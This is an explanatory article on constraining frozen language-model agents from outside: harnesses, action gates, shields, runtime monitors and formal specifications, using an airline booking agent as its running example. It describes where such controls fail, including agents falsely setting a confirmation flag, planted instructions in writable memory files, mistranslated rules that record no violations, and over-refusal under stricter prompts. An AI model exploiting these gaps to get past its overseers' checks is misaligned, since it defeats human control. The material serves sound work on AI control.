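# Cognitive exoskeletons: constraining an AI model from outside, without changing its weights

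## What a cognitive exoskeleton for an AI model is

A cognitive exoskeleton, in artificial intelligence, is an outer layer of instructions, filters, checkers or code that makes a trained AI model keep to rules it might otherwise break. Its builders control the text that goes into the model, the text that may come out, and what other software does with that text. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The name comes from the powered frames that people wear to lift loads or regain movement. The term is rare. Engineers mostly call this kind of layer a harness, scaffolding, guardrails or runtime enforcement, and most of the evidence about such layers uses those terms.

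A typical user of a cognitive exoskeleton is a business that uses an AI model to serve its customers. The business has its own rules about refunds, privacy and who may change an order. These rules change from time to time, and retraining the model for each change would be slow and expensive, even if the model's supplier allowed it.

### A frozen model inside a wrapper

The AI models discussed here are large language models. Such a model $M$ takes in a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability $p_M(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for every token $x_{n+1}$ that could come next. It first turns the sequence into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. It then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token, $z = W_U h$. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. A program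 uses these probabilities to draw a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

The model's weights are the entries of $W_U$ and of the many matrices before it. Training sets these weights, and a *frozen model* is one whose weights don't change after training.

A model produces only tokens. Other software, here called the *wrapper*, does things like look up a flight or send an email. On each turn, the wrapper assembles the model's input, usually from a standing set of instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far, then runs the model and reads the output. It sends ordinary sentences to the user and *tool calls* to the relevant programs. A tool call is a structured request to run a program, query a database or change something in the world. The wrapper adds the result to the conversation before the next turn. An *agent* is a model together with a wrapper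 that lets it act this way over many steps. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, supply a compact notation. They define a harness as "a stateful program that wraps a language model", write $M$ for a fixed model and $H$ for the harness, and treat a run on a task $x$ as a trace $\tau$ drawn from a distribution $p_M(H, x)$. Chance enters through $M$, but $H$ is one of the arguments, so a different $H$ makes different traces likely. The team then searches by computer for the harness with the highest expected score,

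$$H^* = \arg\max_H \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

where $r$ scores a trace. Anyone who wants to constrain a model has a cousin of this problem. $M$ stays as it is, and $H$ must make rule-breaking traces rare, or impossible, without closing off the traces that finish the job.

Changing $H$ can matter a good deal even when $M$ stays the same. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University in Macau, cites a benchmark of long computer tasks on which OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in one commercial coding harness, Claude Code, and 56.8% in another, Codex. Liu warns against treating such gaps as clean estimates of a harness's effect. The scores also measure task completion, not whether the model followed rules.

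*Meta-Harness* adds that the program determines what context the model receives, but this definition is too narrow for constraints. Under Liu's definition, the harness stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps state from one run of the model to the next, constrains the choice of actions, and handles memory and recovery outside the model. From here on, $H$ has this broader sense and includes everything outside the frozen model $M$ that determines its input and what happens to its output. The pair $(M, H)$ is the whole system.

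### An airline agent

The example used from here on is an invented airline, part of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer service agents. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has thirteen tools, six of which can write to the airline's database. It also has a *written policy*, a set of rules in ordinary language about bookings, changes, baggage and refunds. A second language model plays the customer.

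Later benchmarks, including *τ²-Bench* (2025) and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), reuse the airline example. Both include the same central rule that the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" from the customer before any action that updates the booking database. To change a flight, the agent must also first obtain a user id and a reservation id, but a stranger who had both could supply them. A real airline would want a stronger identity check, so the running example adds a stricter rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity *and* get explicit confirmation before it changes a booking.

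In *τ-bench*, code enforces some of the policy's rules, and only the model can ensure that the rest are followed. If the agent tries to pay with a card that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns "Error: payment not found" and no payment happens. This rule is a *hard constraint*, meaning that code outside the model enforces it whatever the model outputs. The free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The baggage rule is therefore a *soft constraint*, which the model has in its instructions but may fail to follow.

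A breach of a soft constraint can also be hard to notice. *τ-bench* grades an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking its replies for required information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can get full marks even if it makes the right change without waiting for the user's "yes".

### Four places where the wrapper can act

The wrapper acts on the instructions given before the model runs, the choice of each token while it runs, the finished message, and the action a tool call would trigger.

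Instructions are the easiest of these to add. The airline can paste its whole policy into the system prompt and leave it there. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a more selective method, in which a small program runs before every call to the model. The program queries a server for the rules that currently apply to the agent and its workflow, then puts them in a block at the start of the system prompt, with the reason for each. Either way, the constraint is soft, meaning that $M$ still assigns some probability to an output that breaks the rule.

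The wrapper has firmer control over token choice, because it can set the probability of any token to zero after the model scores the tokens and before one is drawn. Constrained decoding uses this to guarantee that an output fits a grammar, so the airline could make it impossible for its agent to emit a tool name that does not exist or a booking number in the wrong format. Constrained decoding could not guarantee that the customer agreed to anything, because a grammar specifies only the form of the output. Lamprou, Dai and colleagues (2025) decided against using it in *Lexo*, a system that rewrites suspect software, because it may make the output worse, they wanted the model to write freely in a scratchpad before answering, and some commercial services do not offer it.

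The wrapper can check a finished message before the customer sees it, then withhold it, replace it or send it back for another try. The checker may be a list of forbidden phrases or a *guard model*, a separate model that judges whether a message or a trace breaks a rule. This check could stop the agent from telling the customer about a change that never reached the database, but it couldn't undo a change the agent had already made without permission.

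For that, the airline needs an *action gate*, a check that each tool call must pass before it runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes three common ways to involve a person: the person approves every consequential action in advance, reviews results before the system commits them, or steps in only on a risk signal such as an irreversible operation. The airline's gate could also be a few lines of code that refuse a booking change unless the trace contains an identity check and a "yes".

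An airline interface in *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) comes close to this, but one of its checks still depends on the model. Its tool `get_booking` returns the authenticated customer's booking, so if the tool works as described, the identity check doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Its tool `commit_change` takes an argument named `confirmed`, which the model fills in and could set to "true" even if the customer never agreed. To make confirmation a hard rule, code would have to verify the customer's agreement independently of the model.

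### Fine-tuning and activation editing

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, falls outside the wrapper because it alters the weights, turning $M$ into a different model $M'$. Some researchers choose not to keep $M$ fixed. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), for example, trains the weights and the harness together. When both change, researchers cannot attribute an improvement in the pair to $H$ without a further comparison.

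Activation editing is a closer neighbour, because the weights stay put. *HeadEdit* (2026) starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one desirable and one undesirable, and extracts from them a small set of directions in the hidden state. While the model runs, the method amplifies or damps $h$ along those directions just before the multiplication by $W_U$. In simplified form, let $P$ pick out the part of $h$ that lies along them and let $\alpha$ be the strength of the edit. The new scores are

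$$W_U(h + \alpha P h) = (W_U + \alpha W_U P)\,h,$$

which are exactly the scores that the unedited $h$ would give with a different matrix. An edit to the last hidden state therefore amounts to a change of weights that nobody saved. A wrapper, in the sense used here, begins one step later, at $z$. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, puts the boundary of "scaffolding" in much the same place: the term typically leaves out fine-tuning and the steering of activations, though the site calls it fuzzy.

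*Sysformer* (2025) is a borderline case. It freezes every parameter of the model and leaves the user's words alone, but trains a separate network to transform the numerical form of the system prompt before the model receives it. This is technically a wrapper, since $M$ does not change, but an odd one, because the transformed instruction is a set of vectors rather than a sentence that an airline manager could read and amend.

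The boundary matters in practice because the methods need different kinds of access. Anyone who can send text to a model and receive text back can constrain it through its instructions, messages and actions. Constrained decoding needs the token scores or a supplier that offers the feature, and activation editing needs access to the model's internals.

### Extending and restricting

Most wrappers exist to make models more useful, but the code that extends a model can also restrict it. For example, a model that does long multiplication by predicting tokens can make mistakes, so the wrapper describes a calculator in the system prompt, watches the output for a call to it, runs the calculation and returns the answer. This lets the model multiply more reliably. The code that recognises the call and passes it on can also count the calls, reject some of them or return an error. Likewise, the airline's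 agent uses `commit_change` to change a booking, and if that is the only route to the database, it is also the only place where a refusal is certain to work.

The vocabulary reflects both uses. AISafety.info describes scaffolding as code that augments a model's capabilities, while *Harness Engineering*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, favours "harness" for the tools and practices that keep agents in check. Liu remarks that an animal's harness channels power in a chosen direction, and that description fits both uses.

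Zhou and colleagues place this in a longer history that they call externalization. On their account, developers first looked for a model's abilities in its weights, then in its prompts, and now increasingly in the harness. Memory, skills (procedures in files that the agent loads when it needs them) and protocols (fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents) have all moved outside the model. The theory comes from the psychologist Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts. A shopping list, for example, replaces the task of recalling what to buy with the easier task of reading it, without expanding its owner's memory. A document placed in a model's prompt does something similar.

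Developers can also move rules out of the weights. To change a fact or a policy in the weights, a developer must retrain or edit the model and risk side effects elsewhere, and an auditor cannot easily find the rule among billions of parameters. People can read a permissions file and track its versions. Zhou and colleagues call rules that the harness enforces while the agent runs "externalized governance", and note that one agent can then work under different rules for different users, projects and organisations. However, external memories, skill files and tool descriptions all compete for the limited text that a model can take in at once, and models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input.

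The shopping list analogy fits memory better than rules, however, because a note has no effect if the model ignores it. An action gate still holds when the model ignores it, which is why an airline that distrusts its agent wants one. The review uses "externalization" for both aids that depend on the model's cooperation and barriers that do not.

Liu makes the bolder claim that a model needs the right constraints to be capable. Part of the argument is that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, so checks that catch errors early ought to help it finish. This is plausible, but the experiments Liu cites don't isolate the effect of such checks. Some compare entire harnesses. In another, adding well-made skill files to agents raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, which is evidence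 for extending a model but little evidence about restricting one.

### Who else uses the word

The term "cognitive exoskeleton" has no settled definition. Kozub, who used the exact phrase in 2026, complains that work between people and language models is shallow and loses continuity between sessions. To fix this, Kozub proposes a persistent external structure that governs how a person and an AI system reason together over time and constrains both of them.

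*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) uses "Exoskeleton Reasoning" in a much narrower sense, for a prompt that has the model write an analysis before it answers. In that analysis, the model compares what it learned in training with the supplied document and follows the document where the two conflict. Large models received only the prompt, and the gains varied from model to model. The small model, Humains-Junior, was also fine-tuned, which changed its weights.

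A third meaning comes from software engineering. Programmers use language models to translate code from one language to another or to recover readable code from an opaque component, and the results are often subtly wrong, insecure or slow. *Guarding LLM-aided Software Transformation Tasks via Component Exoskeletons* (Lamprou, Kalhauge and colleagues, 2025) proposes extracting a set of adjustable, deliberately partial specifications from the original component, mostly automatically. A *specification* is a rule stated so precisely that a program can check it. The set, called an exoskeleton, accompanies the component through the transformation and is used to confirm that the new version still meets the specifications.

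*Lexo*, which three of the same researchers built with two colleagues, is an example of such a check. It rewrites software packages that may hide malicious code. A language model reads the package and proposes inputs, and *Lexo* runs the original package on them in isolation and records the outputs. The model then writes a new version from those input-output pairs, without access to the original source, and *Lexo* tests the new code against the pairs. By default, it discards the code and reports an error after three failed revisions. One trial used `flatmap-stream`, a package that stole Bitcoin credentials. Thirteen pairs exercised 74% of its code without triggering the theft, and the rewritten version reproduced all thirteen and contained no malicious code. Of 147 packages, *Lexo* correctly rewrote 86 and rejected the other 61 as beyond its scope. The pairs are a hard constraint on what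 the model may deliver, but only for the behaviour they cover, so an ordinary bug on an untested input would pass.

*Model Medicine* (2026) uses different terms for the same division. It describes a core of weights inside four shells, one made up of instructions and another of the hardware that the model runs on.

Here, a cognitive exoskeleton means the wrapper $H$ when it is used to restrict, that is, anything outside a frozen model that makes the system follow rules. The prompt of Yaron and colleagues qualifies when the model it is used with is frozen, and component exoskeletons qualify as checks on finished output. Kozub's structure only partly fits this definition, because half of what it governs is a human being.

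### How far the comparison with a mechanical exoskeleton goes

The main point of the comparison holds. A mechanical exoskeleton sits outside the body and changes what the wearer can do without changing the muscles. It can limit movement as well as assist it. The arm device in *A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (2025) gives stiff or slow assistance when a task needs stability, and can switch to a "transparent" mode that follows the wearer, for instance during a change of grip. Similarly, a wrapper can check booking changes closely and let questions about departure times straight through.

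The comparison fails on whom the device serves. A mechanical exoskeleton serves its wearer. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) revises a device's behaviour from the wearer's comments and judges it by the activity of the wearer's biceps and triceps, with and without the frame. An airline's wrapper serves the airline and its passengers rather than the model, and its designers judge it by whether bookings came out right and whether any changed without a "yes". In both of these mechanical projects, a language model helps to control the frame and a person wears it, whereas here the model is in the wearer's place.

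The comparison with a physical exoskeleton is also weak on rigidity. A metal joint with a stop at ninety degrees stops every arm at ninety degrees. Of the four places where $H$ can act, instructions set no hard limit, and the other three set one only for what passes through them in a form that the check recognises. A long-running agent can also often rewrite part of its exoskeleton, because it has permission to write to its own memory and skill files, whereas the wearer of a steel frame usually can't reshape it by moving. Liu counts this write access among the risks of the harness, because an attacker who influences one session can plant instructions in those files that alter the agent's behaviour in later ones.

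## Turning a rule into something a machine can enforce

Each time the airline's agent proposes a tool call, the action gate must allow or block it using only a record of what has happened so far. This limits the rules the gate can enforce, however well its programmers write it. Computer scientists worked out this limit long before anyone needed to constrain a language model.

### Safety and liveness

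Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such runs. A *safety property* requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the damage. If $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states and $P$ the property, then

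$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P,$$

where $\beta$ ranges over all possible continuations. "Never change a booking without the customer's confirmation" is a safety property.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning $\alpha$ can rule it out, because some continuation would still satisfy it:

$$\forall \alpha \;\exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

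"Every legitimate request for a change is eventually served" is a liveness property because, however long the customer has waited, the change could still come at the next step. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an instruction like "serve every customer, but never without a confirmation" always splits into these two parts.

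Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor sees only the current run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares several possible runs. Suppose the airline requires that the agent's replies to one customer never depend on another customer's booking. No single run can show a breach, because a breach depends on what the agent would have replied if the other booking had been different. The monitor must also stop a run as soon as it is in breach, even if later steps could correct it, since the program might end before reaching them. And it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that any rule meeting these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

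A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "No customer waits longer than sixty seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the airline limits the agent's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce the rule by halting the agent before it exceeds the limit, but this doesn't help the customer who is waiting.

The same reasoning shows why a gate that can only block cannot guarantee service. An agent could answer every request for a change with an apology and never call `commit_change`. The gate would have no forbidden call to block, and blocking the apologies wouldn't change the booking. The gate can only pass or block what the agent proposes, so if the agent never proposes the change, it never happens. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, a monitor forbids the seller to do anything except deliver, but the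 seller can comply by doing nothing.

A gate that refuses every tool call satisfies every rule of the form "never do this". Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that the strictest possible rule permits nothing. A report that a wrapper allowed no violations therefore means little unless it also gives the system's utility, the share of legitimate tasks the system completed.

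### Monitors that edit

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor more ways to intervene. Their truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitor. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can also add actions of its own, and an *edit automaton* can do all three. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule.

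By this standard, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far is legal, then releases them together. In one example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes three apples, the automaton holds back the "take" and releases it only with a matching payment.

This apparent exception to Schneider's limit depends on the monitor being able to delay actions. An agent that calls `get_booking` needs the result before it can choose its next step, so the gate can't hold the call until the whole conversation has proved acceptable. For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues suggest a stricter standard: when a run obeys the policy, the monitor must let each action through before it processes the next. They prove that under this standard all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly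 the safety properties, provided that the program may attempt actions in any order.

Holding actions back wouldn't guarantee service anyway. When a run never becomes legal, the edit automaton outputs the run's longest legal beginning. If the rule is that every request gets served, and the agent ignores one, the automaton satisfies the rule by leaving that request out of the output. A monitor also can't insert something it can't produce, such as the passwords and secret keys that Ligatti and colleagues mention. The airline's gate could insert a missing identity check but not the customer's "yes".

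### The airline rule as a state machine

Schneider writes enforceable rules as *security automata*, which are state machines that reject any step for which they have no transition. The airline's rule that an identity check and a confirmation must come before any booking change needs three states:

$$\text{unverified} \xrightarrow{\;\text{verify}\;} \text{verified} \xrightarrow{\;\text{yes}\;} \text{confirmed} \xrightarrow{\;\text{change}\;} \text{verified}$$

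Here "verify" means the identity check succeeds, "yes" means the customer explicitly agrees to the details the agent has just listed, and "change" means a call to `commit_change`. Each change uses up the "yes", so the next change needs a new one. The full machine is as follows.

| Current state | verify | yes | change |
|---|---|---|---|
| unverified | go to verified | stay | block |
| verified | stay | go to confirmed | block |
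| confirmed | stay | stay | allow, go to verified |

Other events, such as a search for flights, leave the state as it is.

For example, a customer wants a later flight. The identity check succeeds, and the gate moves from unverified to verified. The agent offers the 18:00 flight for an extra $40, the customer answers "yes", and the gate moves to confirmed. The agent then calls `commit_change`, and the gate lets the call run and returns to verified.

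Now suppose the customer responds to the same offer by asking whether there is anything cheaper, and the agent calls `commit_change` anyway, with the argument `confirmed` set to "true". The gate blocks the call because it is still in the verified state, which has no transition for a change. The value of `confirmed` makes no difference, because the gate relies on its own state.

Schneider's basic monitor would end the session at that point. The airline would rather return an error and let the agent ask again. Schneider considers this option and finds that it doesn't expand the set of enforceable rules.

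The machine fits in a few lines of code, but it works only if the programmers connect it to the agent correctly. The gate must receive every relevant action, and the agent must not be able to write to the gate's state. The programmers must also define "change" to include every action that can alter a booking. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if its author has found every way to send a message. Similarly, if the definition of "change" omits one of the airline's tools that can alter a booking, the gate will allow calls to that tool in any state.

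A real gate would also tie each "yes" to a particular booking and price. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula for airline cancellations, which requires an earlier check that the customer has not yet flown any part of the reservation being cancelled.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

The action gate comes directly from the *shield*, an idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program may try something dangerous to find out what happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a separate program, the shield, between the learner and its surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe. Either way, it interferes only when safety requires it, and its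 builders don't need to understand how the learner works inside. A wrapper can use either arrangement, by offering the agent only the tools that the rules currently allow or by checking each call after the agent proposes it.

A shield also looks ahead, which the airline's state machine does not. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A monitor that steps in when the car is about to cross the edge is too late, since the car had to start braking long before. They therefore compute the shield in advance, as the solution to a game between the system and its environment. Let $F$ be the set of safe states and $\delta(g, x, y)$ the state that follows $g$ when the environment does $x$ and the system does $y$. A standard way to solve the game is to start with $W_0 = F$ and repeatedly discard every state from which the environment could force the system out:

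$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \forall x \;\exists y \;\; \delta(g,x,y) \in W_k \,\}.$$

If there are finitely many states, this process settles on a set $W$, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside $W$. For the car, $W$ excludes every combination of position and speed at which it is too late to brake.

The calculation needs a model of the environment, which can be coarse but must be conservative. A designer can supply one for a robot on a grid of squares. Nobody has a faithful finite model of what an airline's customers might type, so most gates around language model agents check actions at the point where a shield would, but don't calculate what those actions could lead to.

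This loss matters less for the airline's rule than it would for a car. A car keeps moving while the monitor runs, but a booking stays as it is until someone changes it, so refusing a change is nearly always safe. Looking ahead matters more for completing the task. An agent that cancels a ticket before checking that the replacement flight has seats may break no rule and still leave the customer stranded.

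Most shields enforce only safety properties. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) extended the method to liveness. Their shield adjusts the probabilities of a trained robot's actions, and a setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly. In their demonstration, a robot collects rewards on a grid but must keep returning to certain squares. A low $\gamma$ leaves it mostly free to pursue rewards, and raising $\gamma$ makes it return more often. They prove that the shielded robot meets its obligations wherever meeting them is possible. This is consistent with Schneider's result, because the shield has a map of the grid and can steer the robot as well as block its actions. To enforce liveness for an airline, a shield would need a map of which steps lead to a completed change, and the customer has to take some of those steps.

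### From written policy to specification

So far we have assumed that someone has turned the airline's written policy into a specification. This used to be slow work for experts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes how language models have made it practical to automate the translation. Researchers call this automated translation *autoformalization*.

The trouble is that a wrong translation can look just like a right one. Many researchers write specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ always holds, $\mathsf{X}\,p$ that it holds at the next step, and $p \,\mathsf{W}\, q$ that $p$ holds until $q$ does, or forever if $q$ never does. With $v$ for verify, $y$ for yes and $c$ for change, a translator might render the airline's rule as

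$$\neg c \;\mathsf{W}\; \big(v \wedge (\neg c \;\mathsf{W}\; y)\big).$$

This says that no change happens before the identity check, and none after it until the customer says yes. It sounds right, but once the customer has said yes to one change, the formula permits any number of others. To match the state machine, it needs a second part, joined to the first by "and":

$$\mathsf{G}\big(c \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg c \;\mathsf{W}\; y)\big).$$

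The full version now requires another "yes" between each change and the next. On the trace "verify, yes, change, change", the short version allows the second change and the full version blocks it. A syntax checker accepts both versions because both are grammatical. A gate built on the short version would record no violations while the agent rebooked people without asking.

The best-known figures on how often this goes wrong come from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language model agents. It reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without examples, produced grammatical PDDL 96.1% of the time, but kept the original meaning in 24.8% of its translations. The best fine-tuned model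 kept the meaning in 34.2%.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. The task is also narrow. A PDDL problem lists objects, a starting arrangement and a goal, and Planetarium covers only three classical domains, according to *PDDLCoder* (2026). Describing a stack of blocks in this form is rather different from stating when an agent may change a booking.

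Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. They searched six databases in May 2026 and rated nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine for judging how well a body of evidence supports a conclusion. They rated no claim High, two Moderate and seven, including the PDDL range, Very Low. This lowest rating means that the true figure is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. Another of the seven claims is that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that agents complete their tasks. In one study, a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

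Even these ratings may be generous, because the team started every claim at High, whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. Only one person screened the review's original records. Three authors screened the results of a repeated search in September. They agreed well with one another, but they also found ten eligible studies that the first search should have caught.

Newer measurements are better in places, but not conclusive. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested how well small models translate into temporal logic, counting a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the expected one. On its own, Qwen2.5-14B produced grammatical formulas 95.7% of the time and correct ones 68.5% of the time. With a pipeline that includes some symbolic reasoning, its best score for correctness was 78.6%. The pipeline raised Mistral-7B's correct formulas from 7.1% to 40.0% and its grammatical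 ones from 10.0% to 92.8%, so form was evidently easier to repair than meaning. None of these models is close to the current frontier, and stronger ones probably do better.

It is hard to say how much better, partly because translations are difficult to check. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses six planning domains, but can test for equivalent meaning in only three and compares structure in the others. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge any formula that doesn't exactly match the reference, because two faithful translations may use different names for the same thing and the request doesn't come with a formal model in which to compare them. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), which tested Google's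 Gemini 3.1 Pro, also uses a model as judge. The judge is instructed to penalise any confusion between reaching a state at some point and keeping to a condition throughout, which is close to confusing liveness with safety. Such a judge may miss the same errors as the translator, so its scores are less trustworthy than a proof of equivalence.

An airline can check a translation of its policy before accepting it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two criteria. *Coverage* means that every relevant requirement in the written policy appears in the formal one, and *faithfulness* means that the original requirement justifies each formal rule. To check coverage, the method first splits the policy into numbered requirements. To check faithfulness, it has a translator turn each formal rule back into ordinary language without seeing the original wording, then compares the result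 with the original. The short formula above would be translated back as something like "no change before the customer's first yes", and an airline manager could spot the problem without knowing formal logic.

People still need to look for what is missing. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalises a shop's rule that the agent must identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Its illustrative formula accepts only the email lookup, so a shop using it alone would turn away customers who had identified themselves by name and postcode. He and colleagues have a model draft the specifications, then go through the policy by hand, clause by clause. This seems reasonable for an airline with a few dozen rules, and it makes the model's raw accuracy less important. It would be much harder for an organisation with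 thousands of rules that change every week.

### When the translation is right and the rule is wrong

A rule translated perfectly into code may still fit a new case badly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why this is normal in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule is a generalisation that stands in for some purpose. For example, a restaurant puts up a "No dogs" sign to spare its customers annoyance. The rule is over-inclusive, because it keeps out quiet dogs that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive, because it lets in other sources of annoyance.

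The airline's confirmation rule is meant to protect customers from changes they don't want. Suppose a customer who has passed the identity check writes: "Stuck in traffic, going to miss the 17:10. Put me on the next flight with a seat, whatever it costs. Phone dying." The agent finds a seat at 19:30 for an extra $85, lists the details as the policy requires, and asks for a "yes". The customer doesn't reply, so the gate stays in the verified state and blocks the change. The 17:10 leaves, and the ticket becomes worthless under the fare's conditions.

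The gate applied the rule as written, since the customer never agreed to the listed details. But the customer had clearly asked for the change, and they lost their flight because of a rule meant to protect them. The same rule wouldn't stop a thief who passed the identity check with stolen personal details and then typed "yes".

The airline could amend the rule so that permission given in advance counts as confirmation. But then a customer who wrote "whatever it costs" might be charged $900 and reasonably object that they hadn't meant that much. A $100 cap on such changes would help, but it would block the change if the only seat left cost $105. Each amendment is another general rule that gives bad results in some edge cases.

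The airline could instead let the agent consider what the rule is for and make exceptions. Schauer's account also suggests why it might refuse. A rule can take a decision away from someone whose judgement we don't trust, but only if it holds even when that person thinks it shouldn't. An airline that trusted its agent to recognise the deserving exceptions would have less need of a gate. A hard constraint will block some actions that should be allowed, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often such cases arise and on which mistakes the airline can undo afterwards.

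The general terms in a rule also cause trouble, because they have clear cases and doubtful ones. H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it's less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. The airline's word "confirmed" has the same problem. "Yes, please go ahead" is a confirmation, but it's harder to say whether to count "yes, if you can waive the fee", a thumbs-up, or a single "yes" in reply to a message containing two questions.

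A program has to decide whether a thumbs-up counts as confirmation the first time one arrives, whereas a court can leave doubtful cases until someone brings one. Its programmers therefore settle the question in advance, sometimes without noticing. If they accept only the exact word "yes", the gate is predictable but will block many customers who have plainly agreed. A guard model that interprets the reply will handle more phrasings, but it can also be wrong. The gate will still block every change in the verified state, but one misread message is enough to move it to the confirmed state.

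## Rules given as instructions and reasoning steps

An airline can put its written policy in the model's context instead of translating it into code, and rely on the model to follow it. This is the easiest kind of wrapper to build, but also the weakest.

Such a prompt usually contains the rules, sometimes with a reason for each, and states which source takes priority when two conflict. It may also contain worked examples and reasoning steps to follow in order, such as "before any change, quote the words in which the customer agreed". All of this reaches the model as tokens, like the customer's messages. If $r$ stands for the instructions and $x$ for the conversation, adding $r$ changes the probability of an output $y$ from $p_M(y \mid x)$ to $p_M(y \mid r, x)$. Good instructions make rule-breaking outputs rare, but these outputs remain possible because the formula that turns scores into probabilities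 never gives exactly zero, and because the result still depends on $x$, which the customer helps to write.

Stricter wording can also make a model more cautious without making it more accurate. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They separated two quantities. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe ones it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

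$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model tells safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more of both. The average $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. With $d'$ held at 2.4, close to the reported averages, moving from the answering prompts to the refusing ones raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4.0% to 6.7%. An airline that makes its prompt sterner can similarly expect fewer unauthorised changes but more over-blocking. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, gave only 28 to 30 responses under each prompt, so the evidence about them is limited.

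### Exoskeleton Reasoning

A prompt can also specify the steps a model should take before it answers, as the Exoskeleton Reasoning prompt from Yaron and colleagues does. In its main worked example, the supplied text states that the capital of France is London. The model is supposed to recall what it knows, compare that with the text, note the conflict, give the text priority, and answer "London".

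A longer version of the prompt has two more examples. In one, the text includes Germany's population but not its GDP, so the right answer is to give the population and point out that the GDP is missing. In the other, the user asks why a study found that coffee causes cancer, but according to the text, the study found no link.

This behaviour would suit an airline whose baggage rules have changed since the model's training. But it also gives authority to whoever wrote the supplied text, even if the text contains mistakes. Yaron and colleagues warn about this and offer a variant with an exception for dangerous content, such as wrong medical doses.

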